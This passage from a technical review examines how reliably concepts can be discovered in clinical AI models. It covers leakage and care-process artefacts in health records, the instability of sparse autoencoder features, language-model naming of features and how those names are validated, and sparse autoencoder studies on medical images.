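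The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the predictor. In the example, 0.90 and 0.97 both become 1, and the norepinephrine signal disappears. Rounding also removes legitimate clinical information, such as the difference between a heart rate of 101 and one of 170, so some loss of accuracy doesn't prove there was leakage. If the degree matters, adding a separate concept for a very fast heart rate is better. Rounding can also fail, because a model trained to predict the outcome may learn to output "yes" for some patients on norepinephrine whose heart rate is normal. Checking those patients' charts would reveal the error.

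Some researchers defend leakage, for example in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). In practice, if a list of concepts omits norepinephrine, a model that lets information about it through will predict better. Some designs do this openly with a bypass, *f*(*ĉ*, ψ(*x*)), which gives the predictor *f* both the concepts *ĉ* and an unrestricted summary ψ(*x*) of the input. This is reasonable for a hospital that wants only the prediction, but a doctor who wants to correct the concepts still needs to know how much of the prediction depends on the bypass.

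All these measures require the concept's true value, which a discovered concept doesn't have until someone names and defines it. An expert then has to label at least a sample of patients before anyone can measure the leakage.

### Traces of care instead of illness

The timing of a laboratory test can predict survival better than its result. The standard evidence comes from *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), a study of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. It compared how much a test's result and its timing each improved predictions of three-year survival. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and, for repeated tests, the interval since the last one. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone, and timing predicted better than the result for 118 of these. For 233 of 272 tests, simply having an order for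 the test was associated with survival.

One example is the white blood cell count, which rises in many infections. Of patients with a *normal* count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived for three years, compared with 91.4% of patients with a high count at 4 p.m. and 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient is ill. Early-morning tests are also more common among hospital inpatients, which explained part of the difference but not all of it. A few test orders were associated with better survival. This was true of cholesterol tests, for instance, because doctors order them at routine check-ups.

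A discovered concept could fit the name "severe infection" while mostly detecting blood tests at night. When and how often patients are tested can also mislead researchers who look only at the test results. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour glucose pattern in critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that it came at least partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

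Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that records from one hospital can't, in general, be used to remove the traces of care by separating a test's result from the decision to order it. If a database stores lactate as −1 when nobody ordered the test, the "lactate value" also records whether the test was ordered, and a model may learn mostly from the −1. Replacing −1 with an estimated result doesn't solve the problem. If doctors order lactate because they suspect it is high, the results of tested patients don't show what the untested patients' results would have been. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that filled in missing results for 39 laboratory tests and still left part of the testing pattern available to the predictor.

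Keeping only patients who had the test removes the signal from whether it was ordered, but leaves a sicker sample. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. The sickest group had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest group. A study that requires a minimum amount of data from each patient will therefore select sick patients.

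Testing a concept at a second hospital can fail to separate biology from local habits. Shahin and colleagues show this with an invented example of two hospitals that use the same yes-or-no flag for sepsis. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at hospital A and 77.3% at hospital B. Two quite different explanations fit all the data equally well.

| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
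| Patients with sepsis, A and B | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis, A and B | 80% and 80% | 67.6% and 77.3% |
| Deaths among patients without sepsis, A and B | 20% and 20% | 22.7% and 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from A to B | None | 9.6 points more risk |

In the first explanation, sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but a positive flag is more often a false alarm at A, where sepsis is rarer. In the second, the flag is always right and sepsis is deadlier at B. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but no number of additional patients would show which explanation is correct. A concept might also predict equally well at both hospitals only because several differences cancel out. Shahin and colleagues show that exact cancellation is unusual, so equal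 performance is encouraging but not conclusive.

Extra information can settle some of these cases. If the flag makes false-positive and false-negative errors equally often, and at the same rate at both hospitals, the first explanation requires an error rate of at least about 6.3%, so a chart review showing a rate of 2% would rule it out. Measurements that staff take from every patient also help, because nobody decides who receives them. Vital signs in intensive care come closest, although staff may check some patients more often than others.

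Some information enters a health record only after the outcome being predicted. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes alone and reached an AUC of 0.976. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which the hospital finalises after discharge. Another model relied partly on the code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record this minor injury when a patient is stable and has no more serious problems to document. A review of 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict outcomes within a hospital stay found that 37 included codes from the same stay, although the database's documentation warns against this.

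This is outcome leakage, like the "brain bleed" question in the head-injury study. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance and using only entries that the system had stored by then. The time attached to an event isn't enough, because if a nurse draws blood at hour 9 and the result arrives at hour 11, a model predicting at hour 10 can't use that result. A code marked "present on admission" isn't safe either, since coders add that mark after they have assigned the code.

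Agniel and colleagues argue that traces of care are useful information and that researchers should model them openly. They are right about prediction, and a concept based on such traces often just needs an honest name. "Doctor ordered lactate at night" is a clear concept, but the doctor learns only what she already suspected. Such a concept can also stop working when practice changes. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of nurses who have to tick a box for every routine check because it counts towards their job evaluation. Under that rule, the presence of a check reveals much less about the patient.

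### Unstable dictionaries and untrained networks

Even if the inputs contain no leakage, the features of a sparse autoencoder may depend on the random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features recurred when they changed only the random start, so the 21% in FlatASCEND was not an isolated result. TopK autoencoders, the kind used on FlatASCEND, were less stable than those trained with a sparsity penalty, even with the same number of active features.

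Stability also depends on *K*, the number of features active at a time. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when *K* was 64, 56% when it was 128 and almost none when it was 256. More training data made the dictionary more stable at the two lower settings but made almost no difference at 256. A team that raises *K* to improve reconstruction may therefore end up with features that don't reappear when it retrains. Measurements from a single training run predicted which features were stable, with an AUC of 0.869. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which features its clinicians should read first, but would still need to check the important ones by retraining.

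Unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing an unstable feature usually had little effect, and many such features responded to rare words or spellings. As a group, though, the unstable features often spanned a space that reappeared across runs. In the creatinine example, one run might find raised creatinine and low blood pressure, and another their sum and difference. No feature from one run would match a feature from the other, yet both pairs describe exactly the same patients. Comparing such groups is fairer than comparing single features, but a clinician would find it harder to name a plane with no preferred directions than to name a symptom.

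A feature can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, then scored how well short written descriptions matched the features. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

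A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different embeddings, so a feature can respond to "warfarin" even if the network has learned nothing about warfarin. A random transformer also mixes in information from earlier events in a health record, so an autoencoder might find a "sedation" feature like FlatASCEND's just because opioids and propofol often occur together. Such a feature could be clinically real but show nothing about what the model learned in training. Researchers can test for this by running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the record model and looking for the same features.

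Peng and colleagues would reply that a dictionary can generate useful hypotheses without being the only correct one. For example, it might show that a familiar concept nobody had thought to test, such as surprise, predicts whether people click on a headline. Paulo and Belrose similarly call a dictionary a practical way to divide up the embeddings, not a complete list of what the model uses. It doesn't matter where a hypothesis came from if it passes a fair test on new patients.

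This is a good defence as long as the team does the test. If a team checks all 3,072 features of a dictionary like FlatASCEND's against an unrelated outcome, about 154 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team should write the promising ones down as rules that don't depend on the dictionary, such as "opioid and propofol within the same six hours", and test those rules on patients whose data it hasn't used. It also can't conclude much from a concept's absence, since the concept might appear in the next run. The defence doesn't cover explaining a prediction at the bedside. A hospital could freeze one dictionary to keep its explanations consistent, but they would still depend partly on a random start.

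### A checklist

The order of these checks matters, because a leak that the team misses at the start can distort every later result.

1. Early time cut-off. Fix the time of prediction and delete everything the system stored after it. Drop any concept that stops predicting.
2. Hard concept values. Round each concept to yes or no and refit the last layer. If accuracy falls, find out whether the decimals measured severity or some other fact.
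3. Repeated seeds. Retrain with several random starts, including the record model itself if the budget allows, and compare the concept values for the same patients.
4. Random-model baseline. Repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. Don't credit the model's training with any concept that appears there too.
5. Ablation. Remove the concept and measure how much the predictions change, compared with removing random concepts that are active about as often.
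6. Second hospital. Test whether the concept has the same relationship to the outcome. If it doesn't, compare the patients, the testing habits and the concept's error rate at both hospitals before blaming the biology.

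## Naming a discovered concept and checking the name

A sparse autoencoder returns numbered features, and a clinician can't use "feature 2187" until it has a name such as "heart muscle damage". A language model usually writes the names because there are thousands of features. A name is a claim about when the feature is active, so researchers can test it by checking whether a judge who knows only the name can pick out the patients in whom the feature is active.

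### Writing a name and testing it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated both naming and checking for text. They recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens. A language model then read 40 passages per feature, with the active words marked, and wrote a short description of the feature. A second language model used only that description to predict which new passages activated the feature. Naming a million features this way costs about $200, so cost is no longer an obstacle.

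For health records, the procedure would go like this:

1. Run the record model on many patients and note how active the feature is in each stay.
2. Collect the stays with the strongest activity, and add others with moderate and weak activity.
3. Add near misses, which resemble the active stays but leave the feature silent. For a kidney injury feature, these could be patients whose creatinine is high but stable.
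4. Have a clinician or a language model write a name from some of these stays.
5. Give a judge the name and the remaining stays in random order, and ask in which ones the feature is active.
6. Repeat step 5 with names shuffled among the features.

Suppose the judge sees 20 stays, half of them active, and a name passes if at least 15 answers are right. A judge who guesses on every stay would reach 15 about 2% of the time, so in a dictionary of 1,000 useless names, about 20 would pass by luck.

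Paulo and colleagues tested names in two ways. In "detection", the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the name. The two scores can disagree. If a feature is active only when creatinine is rising, the name "creatinine" would score well in fuzzing, because the marked entries are creatinine results, but badly in detection, because nearly every stay includes a creatinine test. Fuzzing scores agreed better with human ratings (a correlation of 0.69 over 81 features) than detection scores did (0.59), but a team should run both.

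### Why the strongest examples mislead

A feature's pattern is clearest in the stays that activate it most. However, Paulo and colleagues found that names written from only the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss much of the feature's weaker activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the same problem, with a judge that was right 85% of the time when it predicted a feature was active but found only 64% of the active cases. In a hospital, the 20 strongest stays for a kidney feature might all be patients on dialysis. The namer would write "dialysis", although the feature is also active in hundreds of patients with a creatinine of 1.7. Drawing examples from the whole range of activation can instead make the name so broad that it means little.

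*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, by Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), reports a more striking failure. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a model of ICU stays and had a language model name each feature from the full records of the patients who activated it most strongly. For one patient who died, the ten strongest features were all active in every patient in the dataset. According to their names, she had "stable vital signs", "tachycardia with hemodynamic instability" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" at the same time. Each name seemed to describe what those few top patients happened to share rather than what activated the feature.

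Near misses, which are concepts similar to the named one, catch names that are roughly right but too loose. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) generate near misses automatically for image models in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*. Suppose a unit responds to golden retrievers, but someone names it "pembroke", a breed of corgi. If the test compares dogs with other animals, the wrong name can score well along with the right one. Hoang and colleagues therefore ask a language model for sibling concepts, such as other breeds, and use an image generator to draw them. The score is the share of pairs in which the unit responds more strongly to a picture of the named concept than to a picture of a sibling. For a feature named "septic shock", the siblings would be shock from heart failure and shock from bleeding, which also involve low blood pressure and many of the same drugs.

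### Shuffled names as a control

A judge can score well even when the name is wrong. Suppose the stays where a kidney feature is active come from very sick patients, and the inactive stays are a random sample of the ICU. A judge given the name "respiratory failure" will look for sick patients and get most answers right, because the test only requires telling sick patients from healthier ones.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a fault of this kind in the public test data for GPT-2 features. The passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activity, so the token that mattered was nearly always the ninth. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language-model judges, which were given the names, reached 0.838. The stored data did not include the marks,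 so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code. Merely counting the marks gave 0.969. The judges may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, their score of 0.838 is weak evidence for the names, because a rule that ignores the names scores higher.

Shuffling the names shows how much of a score depends on them. Chen cut new passages at random positions and had a judge use each feature's name to predict its activity token by token. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.331 with the right names and 0.013 with shuffled names, so nearly all of the 0.331 came from reading the name. Shuffling can't show whether the model learned the concept in training. That requires an untrained copy of the model for comparison, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from networks with random weights.

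### Concepts with variables and hours attached

Yeo and colleagues tried to make concepts easier to name by designing an autoencoder that shows which measurements each concept involves and when. Their Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE) works on a trained model of the first 48 hours in intensive care. It arranges the model's embeddings in a grid with a row for each hour and a column for each of 135 variables, such as creatinine or norepinephrine. Cells without a measurement stay empty. The autoencoder learns 1,280 concepts from this grid.

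Each concept has a non-negative weight for every variable, and all but a few of the weights are zero. The encoder reads up to five variables for each concept and the decoder writes to at most three. At hour *t*, the activity of concept *k* is

*A*(*k*,*t*) = max{0, Σᵥ *W*(*k*,*v*) (*h*(*t*,*v*) · *d*ₖ) + *b*ₖ},

where the sum covers the variables measured in that hour, *h*(*t*,*v*) is the embedding of the cell, *d*ₖ is the concept's direction and *b*ₖ is a constant.

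A small network then places up to four time windows on each concept for each patient. Every window is a bell curve,

*g*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* − μ)² / 2σ²),

with its centre at hour μ and a width σ between half an hour and 12 hours. Suppose a kidney concept in the invented ICU patient has a window centred on hour 18 with σ = 4. The window gives hour 21, when her creatinine was 2.4, a weight of 0.75. Hour 9, when it was 1.7, gets 0.08. The program keeps the 128 strongest of the 5,120 possible windows, and the decoder rebuilds the grid from the activity inside them.

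The dictionary's neat organ-by-organ structure comes partly from expert knowledge built into the design. Yeo and colleagues sorted the variables in advance into ten groups, mostly organ systems, and added a penalty that pushes each concept to stay within one group. With the penalty, 91.9% of concepts had at least two variables from the same group, compared with 36.9% without it. Some concepts learned without the penalty mixed magnesium, albumin and saline.

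### Choosing the concepts behind a prediction

A dictionary that can rebuild the grid also includes much that the prediction doesn't need. TI-SAE therefore has a second network, the selector, which scores every window for each patient and chooses 64. It trains while the record model and the dictionary stay fixed. Its loss has two parts:

(*z*_keep − *z*_model)² + 0.1 × max{0, 0.5 − *s* (*z*_full − *z*_drop)}.

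Each *z* is a risk score before conversion to a probability. In the first part, the score from the chosen windows alone (*z*_keep) should match the original model's score (*z*_model). In the second, the score without those windows (*z*_drop) should be at least 0.5 lower than the score from all the windows (*z*_full) if the model predicts death, or at least 0.5 higher if it predicts survival. The sign *s* is +1 when the model predicts death and −1 when it predicts survival.

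Yeo and colleagues tested faithfulness on five record models. Two were versions of a transformer that sorts values into bins, one of them pretrained. The other three were the published designs HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS. An explanation method ranks a patient's entries by importance. The test replaces the top-ranked entries, from the top 5% to the top 50%, and averages the change in the prediction. A larger change means the method found entries that the model relies on.

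The main version replaces an entry with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable, which keeps the record realistic. Another version uses the median of the training patients. The table shows results averaged over three outcomes and two datasets for TI-SAE and for TSR, a gradient method that scores each entry separately.

| Record model | TI-SAE, nearest value | TSR, nearest value | TI-SAE, median | TSR, median |
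|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with bins | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.098 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.105 |

TI-SAE beats every other method on four of the five models when the test replaces values with the nearest values. If the test uses medians instead, TSR is ahead on four of the five, and the fifth is practically a tie. The nearest value is the more sensible replacement because a median can produce a patient who could not exist, but TI-SAE's lead is not firm, since it depends on this choice.

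On STraTS, TI-SAE loses either way, and with medians it scores below a random ranking (0.025). STraTS averages each layer's output with its input, which makes the embeddings of different cells increasingly similar, so TI-SAE can no longer link a signal to the variable it came from. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging with a standard layer, TI-SAE's score for predicting death in MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to TSR's 0.050. But a hospital would have to retrain its model to make that change, and the main attraction of the method is that it can explain a model the hospital already runs.

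The time windows and organ groups add nothing to faithfulness. In the same task, on the transformer with bins, the full design scored 0.149, compared with 0.145 without the time windows. Removing the organ groups raised the score to 0.184, so keeping concepts within one organ system makes them easier to read but slightly less faithful. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 0.155 with a selector and extra information about which variable each signal came from. A selector without any dictionary reached only 0.038, so a dictionary evidently helps, but it doesn't have to be the one in this design.

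### Organ-failure scores and repeated training

Yeo and colleagues measured clinical plausibility with the SOFA score, which rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. They marked each entry that counted towards a score above zero, such as a creatinine over 1.2 mg/dL, and checked whether the explanation ranked marked entries above the others. The average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.61 on the five models, not far above the 0.5 expected from a random ranking. TI-SAE had the highest AUC on only one model.

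Individual results differ widely from the averages. On the transformer with bins, the AUC was 0.756 when the model predicted death in MIMIC-III but 0.312 when it predicted a long stay in MIMIC-IV, where the explanation tended to rank signs of organ failure below everything else. The explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that predicts long stays from something else, such as feeding tubes or sedation. Comparison with SOFA can't distinguish these possibilities, because SOFA contains no information about what the model uses.

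The TI-SAE paper tested stability by training the whole system from three random starts and pairing the concepts across runs. The variable weights of paired concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.724, and 77% of pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. These higher figures don't necessarily mean TI-SAE is more stable than FlatASCEND, where 21% of features returned, because the measures differ. FlatASCEND compares directions in a 384-dimensional space, while TI-SAE compares short lists of variables that a penalty has already sorted by organ. TI-SAE's random baseline of 0.034 is also too easy to beat, because the real comparison matches each concept to its best partner by variable weights and the baseline doesn't.

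For a clinician, it is more useful to know whether paired concepts are active in the same patients, and that correlation was only 0.408. Two runs might both contain a concept made of creatinine, urea and urine output, but the concept could be active in a different set of patients in each run.

The variable lists were also similar across different record models. Concepts from the transformer with bins and from STraTS had an average similarity of 0.712, almost the same as between two runs on one model. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groupings come largely from the data. If so, a concept's list of variables shows little about what a particular model has learned.

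### Four clinicians and thirty names

Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the 479 concepts that were active in more than 1% of stays. For each concept, it received the three main variables, the odds ratio for death, and up to 20 stays, half chosen for the strongest activity and half for the selector's highest weights. These were all top examples, with no near misses. The input also showed which patients had died, so a name can sound grave or reassuring because of the outcome rather than the measurements.

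Four hospital clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated a stratified random sample of 30 names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Each clinician's mean rating was between 4.07 and 4.40, and no name got a 1. But only 16 of the 30 names got at least a 4 from every rater (the paper reports three raters for this result and four elsewhere), and six got a 2 from at least one rater. The raters often disagreed, with weighted kappas between 0.11 and 0.47.

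Some low ratings went to names that specified a cause, such as "Cardiogenic Shock", when the variables could not distinguish one kind of shock from another. Near misses are meant to expose this error. Other low ratings went to names for concepts linked to survival, where the example patients had followed different clinical courses.

A name can also cover only part of a concept. "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" includes NPH insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients develop worse acidosis. "Sustained Normal Temperature" includes an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but these entries are so rare that the concept works as a temperature detector.

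The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model, including the odds ratio. Their ratings show that the names summarize that evidence reasonably well. A blind test, in which they used the name to predict which other patients activate the concept, would have been harder.

### How much of the benefit comes from the names

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the concepts better explain predictions for individual patients. For each of 50 ICU stays, Claude wrote two short explanations of the predicted risk of death, both based on the full table of values. One also used the five most important TI-SAE concepts, with their names and descriptions. The other used the 75 most important entries according to integrated gradients, a standard way of scoring inputs. The four clinicians compared the explanations without knowing which method was used for each, except when they judged faithfulness.

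| Majority of clinicians preferred | TI-SAE | Input scores | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reasoning in clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| For deciding what to do next | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| For faithfulness to the method's own findings | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The first result is the least surprising, because the question was which text identified clinical concepts instead of listing single abnormalities, and only one of the two texts was written from a list of named concepts. The second result is better evidence of a benefit, although 18 of the 50 comparisons were ties. The two texts did not differ in faithfulness.

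They then removed the names. Claude still received the concepts with their variables and time windows, but the resulting explanations were no longer clearly better than those based on ordinary input scores, so much of the advantage had come from the names.

The invented ICU patient shows why. Without a name, her kidney concept is a list of creatinine, urea and urine output values from hours 14 to 22. A list of high-scoring inputs would contain much the same entries, and a language model with medical knowledge can infer kidney injury from either. It could also easily group the entries itself. A name such as "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output) adds a conclusion that the language model reached in a separate run, from other patients' records.

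Yeo and colleagues reply that such names are possible only with a shared dictionary. A concept recurs in thousands of stays, so examples of it can be collected, whereas a creatinine score for one patient at hour 21 has no counterpart in other patients. This is a fair point, and a clinician may well want knowledge from earlier patients. But the explanation then depends on the name being accurate, and a wrong name can read as smoothly as a right one. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can write a fluent clinical explanation from any source.

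Two more comparisons would separate the possibilities. One is to give Claude the same concepts with shuffled names. If clinicians liked the resulting explanations as much, they would be responding to the style of the text. The other is to group the ordinary input scores by organ system and have a language model name the groups. If that did as well as TI-SAE, the discovered dictionary would add little beyond the organ groups its designers supplied.

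### How many names to check

Nobody will check every name in a large dictionary, so a team has to judge the whole from a sample. Suppose it draws 30 names at random from a dictionary of 1,000, tests each one blind, and 28 pass. The pass rate is 93%, but 30 names is a small sample. The Wilson interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the result:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

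With *p* = 28/30, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 79% to 98%, so the dictionary may hold between 18 and 213 bad names. If the team tested 300 names and 280 passed, the range would shrink to between 44 and 101.

The standard for passing matters as much as the sample size. Of the 30 TI-SAE names, 16 were rated at least "mostly accurate" by every rater, which puts the share of such names in the dictionary between 36% and 70%. Roughly 145 to 306 of the 479 named concepts would then have a name that at least one clinician rates lower. If a name fails only when a rater gives it a 1 or a 2, 24 of the 30 passed, and the estimated number of failing names falls to about 45 to 180. Both ranges are approximate because the formula assumes a simple random sample, and this one was stratified.

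A clinician sees several names at once, which raises the chance of seeing a bad one. If each explanation shows five names, 7% of names are bad, and explanations use all names equally often, about 30% of explanations contain at least one bad name. That share ranges from 9% to 70% across the interval for 28 out of 30. In practice, some concepts appear in far more explanations than others, so the team should check the most frequently used names individually and keep the random sample for the rest.

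## Concepts found in medical images

Features are in some ways easier to interpret in images than in health records. A researcher can view the ten scans that activate a feature most side by side, whereas the examples for a health record feature are whole hospital stays. She can also find the region a feature depends on by covering one part of a scan at a time and measuring how far the feature's activity falls. But this doesn't show what in that region the feature responds to. A feature that depends on the area around the heart in a chest X-ray could respond to an enlarged heart, a pacemaker or a calcified valve. Pixels also contain no words, so the feature's name has to come from a radiologist, a written report on the scan, or another model.

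The work began with chest X-rays. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), Abdulaal and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on X-ray embeddings and composed radiology reports from descriptions of the active features. They derived these descriptions from the reports that accompanied the X-rays. Later studies have tried other kinds of scan, examined the internal features of models that write reports, and searched for unknown signs of disease.

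### Anatomy without reports

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, asked whether concepts also emerge without reports. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans of normal anatomy. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. As a control, they repeated the procedure on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

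The dictionaries reconstructed BiomedParse embeddings well, with an R² of up to 0.941. However, R² also reached 0.915 for the random copy, whose features were of little use for recognising anatomy (an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, against 0.907 for the full BiomedParse embedding). A dictionary can therefore reproduce an embedding closely even when the embedding contains little medical information.

Ten features reached an AUC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of the full BiomedParse embedding's AUC. That percentage overstates how much performance they kept, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the full embedding's. The ten features kept about 73% of the embedding's advantage over guessing. The same calculation gives about 61% for DINOv3.

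To find the features most likely to have a single meaning, Wesp and colleagues took the ten images that activated each feature most and calculated

*M* = *C* × *S*.

*C* measures how much the organs shown in the images overlap. For two images, it is the number of organs they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one shows the liver, spleen and aorta and the other shows the liver, aorta and left kidney, *C* is 2/4, or 0.5. *S* is higher when the ten images concentrate on a few of the 121 labelled organs. Averaged over the best ten features of each dictionary, *M* ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3, from 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse and from 0.04 to 0.20 for the random copy. Surprisingly, DINOv3 generally scored higher than BiomedParse, although it has no medical focus. But *M* only detects concepts that correspond to sets of organs, so it would miss a feature for a kind of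 tissue damage that can occur anywhere in the body.

A vision-language model, MedGemma, then named the 100 highest-scoring features of each model, using five images per feature and data such as the scan type and the patient's age. In a separate run, MedGemma was given the same five images and ranked the feature's name against the names of four other features. It ranked the correct name first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features. Random guessing would average 20 for each model.

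The judge saw the same five images as the namer, so the test shows only that a name fits those images, not that it predicts which new images will activate the feature. The wrong names came from randomly chosen features, so the judge may often have needed only to tell an abdominal CT from a brain MRI. No radiologist checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

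They also tried using the names to search for images. For the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", the DINOv3 features retrieved abdominal CT scans, while the BiomedParse features retrieved chest images because their dictionary contained no feature specific to abdominal CT. Neither set of features could reliably account for the patient's age. One query can't establish how well the search works in general.

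### Inside a model that writes reports

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report and can use earlier images and reports as well as the new X-ray. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the model's middle layer and had GPT-4o name nearly all of them. A language model then used each name to predict which of 200 further examples activated the feature.

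Only 288 names (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. The successful names included chest tubes being placed or removed (0.96), the use of "however" to introduce a possible problem (0.93), a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89) and fluid around the lungs (0.84). Most of the names that failed were too general. Seventeen features shared the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit a large share of chest X-ray reports.

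Bouzid and colleagues gave the namer and the judge only text, because they did not trust GPT-4 models to interpret X-rays. Most of the data behind the features was also text, since the team kept only one of the 1,369 tokens that represent each image. The chest tube feature may therefore respond to the words "chest tube" in an earlier report rather than to a tube on the X-ray, and the judge can't distinguish these cases without the X-ray.

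Steering offers a different check. If a feature is named correctly and the model uses it, strengthening it should add the named content to the report. Bouzid and colleagues added the feature's direction *d* to the embedding *h* of every token,

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

with α = 10, and generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. A language model compared each report with the original and scored the intended and unintended changes from 0 to 1. These are three of their examples:

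| Feature | What changed in the report | Intended change | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings described without earlier images | Comparisons with the earlier X-ray disappeared | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fluid around the lungs | A small fluid collection appeared on the left, and a shadow became possible lung collapse as well as possible infection | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Doctor notified of findings by telephone | A collapsed lung and more fluid appeared, but no telephone call | 0.1 | 0.7 |

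The first row is the clearest success, but its score is still too generous. The language model counted no unintended changes, although the outline of the heart went from "unchanged" in the original report to "unremarkable" in the steered one. An enlarged heart can be unchanged without being unremarkable, so the steered report contained a new claim.

The failed telephone example may still hint at what the feature represents. Radiologists telephone about urgent findings such as a collapsed lung, so the feature might have more to do with urgency than with telephones. But the steering could equally have disrupted the report.

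Such failures were common. Across the tested features, about 35% of reports didn't change, and no feature produced only the intended changes in more than 11.3% of reports. Some unchanged reports aren't real failures, since a report that already describes fluid on both sides has little more to add. Steering tended to work better with features that were active more often in the training data.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, got more useful results by choosing features for their effects instead of their names. In each of three other models that write chest X-ray reports, they picked about 500 features per layer whose activity differed most between the model's worst and best reports. They removed these features one at a time and counted the errors in new reports. If removing a feature reduced errors, they suppressed it from then on,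 and if removing it increased errors, they doubled its strength. Like Sainsbury and colleagues with FlatASCEND, they added only the resulting difference to the embedding, which avoids the reconstruction error.

On the test set, a composite quality score rose from 31.5 to 33.2, from 33.3 to 35.7 and from 25.0 to 29.2 for the three models, relative gains of 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%. GREEN, the language model that counts errors, had guided the choice of features and makes up 40% of the composite score. But RadGraph, a separate measure of whether reports agree on the findings, also rose for all three models. These automatic scores compare a report with the one a radiologist wrote. The gains show that the features affect errors, but not what any feature means, and the method would work equally well with features that nobody can name.

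### Coloured stickers on harmless moles

A concept unrelated to disease can be useful because it can reveal that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature. In the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs, many images of benign lesions come from one source that placed coloured patches on the skin. A classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign, and then miss a cancer photographed beside one.

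Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, describe a way to find such cues in unlabelled images. A vision-language model writes 16 descriptions of each image. A second model, CLIP, turns images and descriptions into vectors and scores each description by

score = log [exp(*t* · *v* / τ) / Σ exp(*t* · *v*′ / τ)],

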